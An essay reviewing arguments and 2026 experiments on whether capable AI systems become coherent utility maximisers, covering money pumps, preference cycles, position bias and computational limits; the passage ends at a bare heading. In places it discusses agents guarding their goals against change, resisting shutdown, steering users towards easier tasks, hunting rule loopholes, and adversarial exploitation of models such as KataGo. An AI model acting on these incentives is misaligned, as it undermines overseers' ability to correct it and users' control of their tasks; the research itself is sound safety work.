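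An agent can also care about both results and conduct. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at all times. Bob won't steal even if stealing would clear the debt sooner, so an observer who assumes he values only his final bank balance will think he has made a mistake. An AI system might similarly aim to finish its projects and never to deceive its users. Coherence would then give us some reason to expect it not to waste money on those projects, but no reason to expect it to lie to finish them.

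## Will training and competition make AI systems coherent?

The second premise of the argument about AI is that advanced systems will avoid dominated strategies. Even if coherence would help an AI system pursue its aims, something still has to make the system coherent. Developers might design out dominated strategies, training might penalize them, a system might rewrite itself to remove them, or rivals might profit from any system that kept using them. All four mechanisms depend on how often these strategies leave the system worse off.

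### Design and training

Bales doubts this premise, but he makes a good short case for it. Developers work to make their systems competent, people will keep the most capable systems and drop the others, and AI will help to train its own successors. If exploitable preferences make systems less competent, all of this should make such preferences rarer.

Yet similar pressures have left many exploitable institutions in place. Companies face ruthless competition, but many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one Condorcet described. A country may prefer X to Y under one government, Y to Z under the next, and Z to X under a third. Bales infers that these cycles either do little harm or come with benefits that outweigh the harm. He also suggests that a more intelligent system may find it harder to be consistent, because it draws finer distinctions and so has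 more preferences that can conflict.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The forum post *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky on an agent that trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples, losing one apple. If apples count towards the reward, training will tend to remove this pattern. Yudkowsky thinks that many such local corrections can add up to rough coherence, much as someone who gets each step of a calculation right reaches a true answer without checking it against all the numbers.

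But training corrects a fault only in proportion to how much the fault reduces average performance. Suppose a delivery robot has a preference cycle that wastes five minutes on one trip in 10,000. The average loss is 0.03 seconds per trip. A change that made every trip one second faster would save about 33 times as much time as removing the cycle, even if it left the cycle in place or added another like it.

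A comment on *Agency and Coherence* makes a similar point about speed. It compares an agent that is always coherent with one that takes 1% less time per step but is incoherent on 1% of its steps. If a single incoherent step loses the race, the faster agent still wins more often than not in races of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over 50%. The coherent agent has the advantage in longer races, so long tasks should favour coherence more than short ones do.

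### Systems that rewrite themselves

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to consider losses it had never suffered, so rare situations would matter more to it than they do in training. Bales points out that such a system would also have a reason not to repair its preference cycle.

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing a successor. It gives the successor a consistent ranking, with A first, B second and C third. If the successor holds C, it will pay to swap C for A. But the first system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor has paid to get something worse. The same problem arises whichever of the three preferences the system reverses.

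However, the successor stops paying once it has A, while a dealer could keep charging the original system for trades around the cycle. A system that expected to meet such a dealer would probably accept the loss that comes with the repair, but one that expected only ordinary offers might not.

Many writers on AI also expect an agent to protect its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates this with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone changed that goal, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. This suggests that a self-modifying system would readily repair inconsistent spending, such as the hospital's two prices for a life, but would be more reluctant to repair a cycle among its final goals. Tarsney assumes in his analysis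 that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will eliminate agents that don't.

### Rivals who profit from mistakes

*Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of simple agents that copy themselves and respond to each situation with fixed, randomly chosen reflexes. Some turn one situation into another and then back again, and gain nothing. Others keep moving towards situations that help them reproduce, and they gradually take over. At first, an incoherent agent loses only when it happens to meet a situation that exposes its fault. Once coherent agents exist, they can look for such faults and exploit them.

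Developers train most machine-learning models without other agents, so on this account the models face less pressure towards coherence than they would among hostile agents. That pressure may still add up over a long enough training run.

Training with opponents doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the faults, though. KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself, so it faced a strong opponent in every game. But its copies shared its blind spot for rings of stones, and this weakness didn't lose it games until researchers trained a different program to attack it.

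According to Bales, a would-be exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to make the right offers. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, only someone who can get the mineral can exploit the cycle. These conditions may be easier to meet with an AI system than with a person. Anyone with access to a copy of the system can test it thousands of times, and a fault in one copy is usually in all the others.

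A perfectly coherent agent can still lose to a fraudster who lies to it, an investor who understands the market better, or a country that threatens it with force. So Bales argues that teaching a system about finance might protect it more than removing its last preference cycle.

Competition between exploiters may even protect their victims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility, and von Widekind (2008) on how such preferences can survive evolution. Suppose a waiter charges a customer $1 for each swap around a cycle of pizzas. A second waiter could offer the same swaps for 50 cents, and a third for a penny. The customer would keep swapping pizzas but would lose very little money.

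### Lapses that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's own claim about AI is more cautious than the premise that Bales attacks. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any incoherence that humans could easily predict, at least where finding a better alternative takes little computation. The agent may still have lapses, but we couldn't predict what they would be. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster knows that grandmasters sometimes blunder, but can't plan a game around a particular blunder.

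This version allows for limited computing power and does not require the agent to be safe from every possible dealer. Yudkowsky also says that a powerful system could be an exception to the prediction, for instance if someone ran a fixed set of algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and kept the system from improving itself. He gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimisation.

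Bales's view is fairly close to this. He thinks exploitation will probably push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations that they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is a much weaker claim than that they will become expected utility maximisers.

KataGo is a partial counterexample even to the cautious claim. A human player who had learned the attack could reliably use it to beat a superhuman program. Yudkowsky could reply that KataGo's training was strong but not general, since it covered one game against one kind of opponent, and that people found the weakness only with a computer's help. But people will also have computers to help them find faults in future systems, so a system that looks coherent to an unaided human may not look coherent to everyone who deals with it.

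### The cost of full coherence

To maximise expected utility, an agent may have to consider many choices together. Suppose shares in an umbrella company gain £3 in a wet summer and lose £2 in a dry one, while shares in an ice-cream company do the reverse. A cautious investor might turn down either share by itself, but together they gain £1 whatever the weather. With 50 shares to accept or refuse, there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible portfolios. An investor doesn't have to check them all, but there may be no shortcut that always finds the best one.

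Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, works out which agents can maximise expected utility in a reasonable time. Choices are tractable if a computer can make them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the options' description. The results depend on widely accepted conjectures, such as that no algorithm can solve NP-hard problems this fast.

The simplest result covers agents that don't care which choice a benefit comes from, like an investor for whom a pound from one share is as good as a pound from another. Camara proves that such an agent can tractably maximise expected utility only if its utility function has the form

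u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the result of choice i. An agent with this kind of function can make each choice separately and ignore the rest. If the investor cares about total income, the formula also makes her neutral about risk, so she values an even chance of £100 exactly as much as £50. The cautious investor who sees that two risky shares make a safe pair does not fit the formula.

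A second result covers agents that do care where a benefit comes from, and it allows a limited number of choices to affect one another. Camara's example is someone deciding where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. They can work out what they would buy in each place and then choose the place. The problem stays manageable because sunscreen and coats affect each other only through the choice of where to live.

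Camara shows that, for many goals that aren't of a manageable kind, no tractable method can both satisfy the axioms of expected utility and guarantee the agent any fixed share of the best result it could have got. If the agent gives up the axioms, approximate methods can guarantee it a substantial share, such as a half or two-thirds. An agent that keeps the axioms will make choices that fit some utility function, but not one that matches its goal.

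In this case, an agent with limited computing time can do better by its own standards if its choices don't fit any utility function. This is a serious problem for the premise that capable systems will become coherent, because coherence was supposed to save an agent from waste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly conclude that maximising expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources.

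However, Camara's guarantees concern the worst cases, and the choices that an AI system faces may be much easier. Bales adds that an agent can make the calculation manageable by ignoring fine details, though it will miss some that matter. A system that approximates expected utility maximisation well enough will also be hard to tell apart from one that achieves it. So computational limits rule out full coherence for many agents, but we can't infer from them how far short a real system will fall.

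### Choosing by predicting the next word

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. The system then outputs the most likely word or picks one at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no increase in size will make such a system consistent, because finding the most likely answer is a different task from finding the best option.

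Suppose that, when we ask a model to choose between two of three options, its probabilities reflect its uncertainty about which ranking to follow:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

A beats B in the first and third rankings, so the model chooses A over B with 60% probability. It also chooses B over C and C over A with 60% probability. If it always outputs the most likely answer, it in effect takes a majority vote among the rankings, and its preferences form a cycle. If it instead picks each answer at random with these probabilities, its three choices will form a cycle about 28% of the time, since 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28.

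Goldstein builds a Dutch book in a similar way. When asked to price bets that pay $100, his imagined model will buy a bet on one event for $30, buy a bet on a second event for $40, and sell for $30 a bet that one or the other will happen. The two events can't both happen, so the payouts cancel and the model loses $40 whatever happens.

The example works only if the model is unsure about the rankings. If one ranking had a probability above 50%, it would win every vote and the most likely answers would be consistent. Goldstein expects models to stay unsure because the text they learn from contains many different views and because training penalises extreme predictions. That is plausible for a model that has learned only to predict text, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for settling on the better option however much the views in the text vary.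 Goldstein says this training makes no difference because the model still produces probabilities, but it does matter if it changes those probabilities enough.

He also assumes that each question comes in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers and can make the next one fit them, so he accepts that it could in principle be consistent. He compares this to resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to an earlier decision.

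Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a rogue AI, and that short conversations might be safer than long ones. Money pumps would work best on a system that kept no record of its trades, but a system that managed its own money would probably keep one, because it would need the record to know its balance.

### Rewards for more than outcomes

Developers also choose what to reward a system for, and they don't have to reward only outcomes. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training systems to obey absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on taking more than a small risk of killing someone.

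A painkiller might cure headaches but have a 50% chance of killing the patient. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a medical system earns a reward when the patient recovers and a heavy penalty when the patient dies. Barrington would penalise the system for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable. Another option is to build the system in two parts, one that proposes whatever it predicts will earn the most reward and one that vetoes anything too risky. The first part can act only through the second, so it learns to stop proposing acts that the second will veto.

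The resulting system does not maximise expected utility. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger would kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, it would only frighten her. Ronnie's rule allows him a 1% risk of killing, so he should pull the trigger, but only while he doesn't know whether the next chamber is loaded. If he knew it was, the rule would forbid pulling the trigger, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her.

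It seems to follow that Ronnie would pay a dollar not to find out which chamber is next, because pulling the trigger after finding out could mean knowingly killing Amber, which his rule forbids. The payment looks wasteful, since he could find out and pull the trigger anyway, but Barrington argues that an agent like this isn't worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone. Training wouldn't push it to change either, because breaking the rule would lower its reward.

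This seems right, because training pushes a system towards whatever earns reward, and a developer could reward something other than expected utility over outcomes. But the developer still has to specify the rule well. Barrington accepts that the system will have a reason to look for loopholes. For example, it could split a forbidden risk into many small steps, each of which the rule would allow. To prevent this, Barrington proposes allowing less risk at each step as the total rises.

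### Training agents to have preferential gaps

EJT has proposed deliberately training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, to stop them from resisting shutdown. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes recent experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have such preferences in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares.

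Cullen and colleagues wanted agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each available history length. Usefulness measures how well the agent performs given the length of the history.

They trained the agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified case with ten runs and two possible lengths, a perfect run earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of the same length. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5 points. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time earns about 8.0 on average. If the agent can't remember its earlier runs, tossing a fair coin is the best strategy. It also has to perform well in runs of both lengths, because poor runs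 earn fewer points.

The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. So optimisation can produce agents that perform well but lack a preference between some pairs of options. Agents with these preferential gaps can also avoid dominated strategies if they take account of the options they have turned down, so the threat of exploitation need not undo this training.

An even split between short and long runs doesn't prove that an agent has a preferential gap, because an indifferent agent might also split evenly. Researchers would also have to check that the split stays even after a small improvement to the long runs. Training also makes these agents maximisers in one sense. In the simplified case, the agent that tosses a coin maximises its expected total over the ten runs, even though it shows no preference between lengths in any single run.

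Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to extend the idea from run lengths to the tasks that people give an AI assistant. If an assistant earns reward for completing whatever task its user sets, and cares about its total reward, it has an incentive to steer the user towards easier tasks. They suggest giving it complete preferences over the ways it could carry out a given series of tasks, but preferential gaps between different series. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it got.

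They say that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale. An agent in a gridworld has only a few ways to make a run longer, and researchers can count how often it uses each one. But an assistant could influence its user's next request through almost anything it writes, including how difficult it makes the current task sound.

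## Are language models' preferences coherent, and more so in more capable models?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences are largely coherent, and more so in larger and more capable models. If so, Goldstein's argument that no increase in size will make these models fully consistent may matter little in practice, because the inconsistencies would keep shrinking as models grow. Experiments from 2026 only partly support Mazeika's findings. More capable models tend to show fewer preference cycles, but many models still change their choices when the same options appear in a different order, and a model can look coherent on one test and incoherent on another.

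### How to measure a model's preferences

Researchers usually show a model two options, labelled A and B, and require it to pick one. They repeat this for many pairs, often several times each. Mazeika and colleagues' options included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers then look for a scale that fits the choices. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option *i* a score θᵢ and predicts that the chooser will pick *i* over *j* with probability

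P(*i* over *j*) = e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

If three options score 2, 1 and 0, the best should beat the middle one 73% of the time and the worst one 88% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues used a similar model, developed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each option's score varies randomly each time and the chooser picks whichever option scores higher then.

Researchers can fit such a scale to any set of choices, including cyclic ones. If an agent always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, which is no better than guessing. Researchers therefore also check how well the scale predicts the choices, and count how many sets of three options form a cycle.

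An agent that tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options will produce a cycle 25% of the time. An agent with a consistent ranking will also produce some cycles if it doesn't always follow the ranking. If it follows the ranking with probability *q* on each pair, its three choices form a cycle with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is 9% for an agent that is 90% reliable and about 1% for one that is 99% reliable. So a newer model that shows fewer cycles than an older one may have fewer cyclic preferences, or it may just follow the same kind of ranking more reliably.

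### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues suspected that a model's stated preferences may differ from its choices when those choices have consequences, so they made models start work on whichever task they picked. They tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on a widely used capability index, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both score 57. Newer models have since scored higher.

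In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers created the rest by letting models write about anything they liked, then coming up with questions that such writing would answer. In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the work on these tasks after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), without warning the models.

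The models had strong preferences and largely shared them. Nearly all of them liked the made-up questions best, followed by explaining a concept and troubleshooting. They avoided recommending products, making ethical judgments, and answering questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Given a short and a long version of the same task, they picked the short one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

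More capable models also produced fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, so capability accounts for about 45% of the variation in that logarithm between models. The result held for six other measures of capability, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. But more capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted probabilities were further from 50%. Each model saw each pair only once, so part of the fall in cycles may just reflect these stronger preferences.

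Position bias is a further complication because it can produce cycles. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two professional tasks that it otherwise liked equally, it favoured the first by odds of 257 to 1. The researchers randomised the order of each pair, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with the 13 remaining models.

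Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable if the question is whether the model can be exploited. A dealer who controlled the order of the options would find a strong position bias easier to exploit than a cycle, since he could put the trade he wanted in the position the model favors. But the cause matters if the question is whether more capable models have more coherent values. A model that learns to read both options before answering may make fewer cyclic choices without its values becoming more consistent.

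### Seven steps up a ladder

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ask whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new options, because they put little weight on a utility scale that fits a fixed list. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each, three worse than the original and three better. For example, an outcome about owning a generator might range from a very poor generator to an excellent one. Human reviewers went through these seven-step ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a sensible order. After this review, 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

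Each model then compared every step of every ladder with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with the order of the options reversed half the time. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve passes the test, which Ajayi and colleagues call strict monotonicity, if it never falls as the outcome improves. For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% pass, but would fail if the fifth were 48%. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed, where "reasoning" means that the model worked through the question in writing before answering.

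| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | |

The failures don't come from confusion about the ladders. GPT-5.4 with reasoning agreed with the intended order in 99.4% of direct comparisons between a ladder's steps, yet 41% of its curves had at least one reversal when it compared those same steps with something else.

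Size didn't help much. Mini is smaller than GPT-5.4 but did better both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, may make the small model more coherent than its teacher. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, and Nano with reasoning easily beat GPT-5.4 without it. But reasoning barely helped Nemotron and made GLM-4.5 worse, so the evidence that reasoning matters more than size comes mainly from one family of models.

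Most of the reversals were small, and a smooth curve that never falls fits the win rates closely for nearly every model. A dealer could also build a preference cycle from a reversal only if the win rate fell from above 50% to below it. If a model chooses a decent generator over some statement 90% of the time, and an excellent generator over the same statement 80% of the time, it still prefers both generators to the statement, so there is no cycle. The share of curves with a cycle of this kind can't exceed the share that failed the test, and may be much lower.

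Ajayi and colleagues also found that models did worst on ladders about religion and personal freedom and best on ladders about life and species. They think the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the texts they learned from. They may be right, but religion had only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, so a few badly written steps could explain the difference.

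### Why the two tests can disagree

A model that always picks the first option would get very different results on these tests. Wang and colleagues would find cycles in a quarter of its triples, as many as if it chose by coin flip. Ajayi and colleagues would give it a perfect score, because each step of a ladder would come first in half of its comparisons and win exactly those, so the win rate would never fall from one step to the next.

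Ajayi and colleagues guard against this by also testing whether each curve reliably rises. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score of any model, but only 58% of its curves reliably rose, the lowest share in the study. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had one of the lowest monotonicity scores, but 86% of its curves reliably rose. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from curves that hardly moved, since a model that responds to every step has more chances to fail the monotonicity test. A flat curve is still reasonable if the model gives much more weight to the other statement than to the quality of a generator.

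A flat curve could also reveal a preferential gap. The curve for the owner with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the album would stay near 50% through several improvements to the egg, while an indifferent owner's curve would rise at the first improvement. Ajayi and colleagues don't use their ladders this way, and anyone who did would first have to rule out position bias, which produces the same curve.

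The two studies disagree about whether coherence increases with capability, but reasoning may explain much of the disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' sample, seven of the nine models that scored above 37 on the capability index could reason before answering, compared with only three of the nine below 37. The models that reasoned also had less position bias. Between two equally preferred questions, an average model with reasoning would pick the one in its favoured position about 63% of the time, and one without reasoning about 79%. So the trend Wang and colleagues found could come partly from reasoning rather than general capability, which would fit what Ajayi and colleagues saw in the GPT-5.4 models. Someone could check this by testing each of the 20 models with and without reasoning, where the developer allows it.

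### One unreliable ranking, or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that cycles in a model's choices don't come from a single ranking that the model follows unreliably. They gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) four sets of 50 items and asked about every pair within each set. Depending on the set, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the American city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life.

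If a model's choices came from a single ranking plus independent random noise, they would satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, must pick *x* over *z* at least as often as the larger of those two figures. For example, if it picks *x* over *y* 70% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time, it must pick *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of this condition. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was larger than a single noisy ranking could produce by chance, and it remained when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

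Some of the violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

But choices can violate the condition without forming a cycle. Someone might always take the egg and a dollar over the egg alone, but choose between the egg and the album more or less arbitrarily, taking the egg 60% of the time with or without the dollar. These choices fit a ranking with the egg and dollar first, the egg second and the album third. Yet the condition requires this person to take the egg and dollar over the album every time. The condition fails here because it assumes independent noise, but whatever makes the egg appealing on a given day also makes the egg with a dollar appealing. Chawla and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish this kind of correlated noise from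 their own explanation.

Their explanation is that a model has several consistent rankings and uses a different one on different occasions. Condorcet's three voters produced a cycle in a similar way, and Goldstein's imagined language model did too. Chawla and colleagues fit the choices with a mixture of Bradley–Terry scales, in which

P(*i* over *j*) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × Pₖ(*i* over *j*)]

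Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking *k*, Pₖ is the Bradley–Terry probability for that ranking, and αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the ranking and picks at random. The sum runs over up to five rankings. The effective number of rankings summarises the result. It is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally often, and about 1.4 if it uses one 90% of the time and another 10%.

Human answers to the runaway-car question had an effective number of 2.57 rankings. The main human ranking, which accounted for 59% of the choices, protected children and pregnant women. Another, which accounted for 26%, protected doctors and executives instead. Google's Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the main human one. DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 4.89, but this is so close to the limit of five that it may not mean much. In tests on simulated data, the method was good at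 recovering up to four rankings but less reliable with five.

In tests by Chawla and colleagues, the mixture usually predicted a model's choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single scale did. This supports the idea that models have several rankings. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture settled on a single ranking, so something else must explain any violations there. Models also seemed to have several rankings for matters of fact. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared 50 cities by population, it put Denver third on two of its rankings and 41st on its main one. Denver has only one population, so these rankings reflect confusion about Denver rather than different values. Some of the apparent moral rankings could be confusion too.

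### Moral principles in two orders

If models do switch between consistent rankings, their choice probabilities should fit some mixture of rankings. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* and found that most don't. They used seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty, and care for people's physical well-being. Each question described two violations and asked which was morally worse. The researchers used six sets of violations, ranging from the most to the least severe, and presented each set in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of choices, each covering all 21 pairs of principles.

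Wasson and colleagues read off each model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't have to estimate them from repeated trials as researchers must with people. They then applied three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | Some ranking agrees with at least 50% of the probability on every pair | 36 of 60 |
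| One ranking, closely followed | Some ranking agrees with at least 90% of the probability on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Some mixture of consistent rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The loosest standard is hard to meet by chance. Seven options can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but there are about 2.1 million ways to choose between all 21 pairs. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would fit a ranking in about one of every 416 sets, so 36 out of 60 is far from random. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, six of them closely.

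The standard for mixtures includes the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to human choices, plus extra conditions for larger sets of options. It isn't simply weaker than the other standards, because a model that always picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, but picks *x* over *z* only half the time, loosely follows a ranking but fits no mixture. If the model used a consistent ranking for each choice, *x* would have to rank above *z* every time.

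In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order in which the two violations appeared either changed the ranking or made a consistent set of choices inconsistent. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

Averaging hides these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking and fit a mixture. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as people do. Gemini's averaged choices fit a mixture, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

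This casts some doubt on the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues found. They combined data from four wordings and both orders, which may make choices look more like a mixture than they are. Some of the rankings they recovered may hold only for a particular wording or order. But Wasson and colleagues tested different models, all without reasoning, and required an exact fit, whereas Chawla and colleagues asked only whether several rankings predict choices better than one. A mixture can be a useful approximation even if it fails an exact test.

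### Transitive investors with a favourite position

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found very few cycles when they asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning.

To test for cycles, the researchers took sets of three portfolios in which a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. A model choosing at random would pass half of these checks. Eleven of the models passed at least 95.7%, and four of those passed every one. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7%. No model favoured a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative.

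But the models did badly when the two portfolios were identical. An unbiased model would give A and B the same probability. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with a split of roughly 58% to 42%, and several models gave nearly all the probability to one letter. Adding a third portfolio plainly worse than both also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

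A model can pass the test for cycles despite such a strong position bias because Buchanan and Foster remove the bias first. They show each pair in both orders and take half the difference between the results. Suppose a model slightly prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y, which adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing X, but its bias adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing whichever comes first. When X comes first, the log-odds of choosing the first option are 3 + 1 = 4. When Y comes first, they are 3 − 1 = 2. Half the difference is 1, so the method correctly finds the slight preference for X, even though the model will usually choose whichever portfolio comes first.

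The test therefore shows that these models have consistent underlying preferences about risk and return, but not that their actual choices are consistent when two portfolios are close. Buchanan and Foster point out that the bias makes no difference to the investor when the portfolios are identical, and that it changes choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. It is also easier to be consistent in this task than when choosing between loyalty and fairness, because each option consists of two numbers.

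All 12 models avoided risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Their estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a risky portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. At a β of 0.003, the risky portfolio has a utility of 7.0 and the safer one 4.6. At 0.011, the risky one has a utility of −1.0 and the safer one 3.6. So an investor who switched from one model to the other could end up with a different portfolio without changing a word of the instructions.

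### Do the preferences lead to action?

A money pump works only on an agent that will give something up for what it prefers. In a related study, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect, according to Wang and colleagues. They call this a "utility-behavior gap" in the subtitle of their paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked but not try harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

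The models may simply have been doing their best already, with no extra effort to give. But if the gap is real, it weakens the case for expecting language models to become coherent under pressure from losses. The plate owner in Byrnes's example had a reason to change because the lost 75 cents mattered for other things. Even a model with consistent rankings would have no such reason if its preferences didn't motivate it.

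Wang and colleagues come closer to real stakes by making models start the tasks they choose. But the model gives up only the other task, and never has to spend any of a budget that it could have used for something else.

None of these experiments runs a money pump on a model, although Wang and colleagues mention Dutch books as a security risk, and Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could drain an investor's wealth through a model with cyclic preferences. The experiments also don't repair a cycle and then test the model for others. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two lower levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched both targets. This shows that developers can change a preference deliberately, but the model had almost no cycles to begin with, so the result is little evidence of whether repairing one cycle would leave or create another.

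The portfolio results suggest how a money pump might work. Suppose a dealer found three portfolios over which Claude 4.5 Haiku's preferences formed a cycle, and took 0.1 percentage points off the expected return at each swap. After three swaps, the model would have its original portfolio with the same risk but an expected return 0.3 points lower. If someone then showed it both versions side by side, it would very probably pick the original, since it always favoured the better portfolio when one was plainly better. But Buchanan and Foster asked every question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its earlier choices. The experiments therefore don't show whether a system with a record of its trades would review those trades before accepting the next offer.

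## Do more capable models act more consistently on long tasks?

Most experiments on language models' preferences look at one choice at a time. A long task requires many choices that serve the same end, so it tests whether a model acts consistently, which is different from having coherent preferences. An archer with a shaky hand acts inconsistently even though he has a single goal, because he aims every arrow at the same target but misses in all directions. A builder who prefers fitting kitchens to bathrooms, bathrooms to roofs, and roofs to kitchens has a preference cycle, but he may still work steadily and finish every job he starts.

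### A survey on intelligence and coherence

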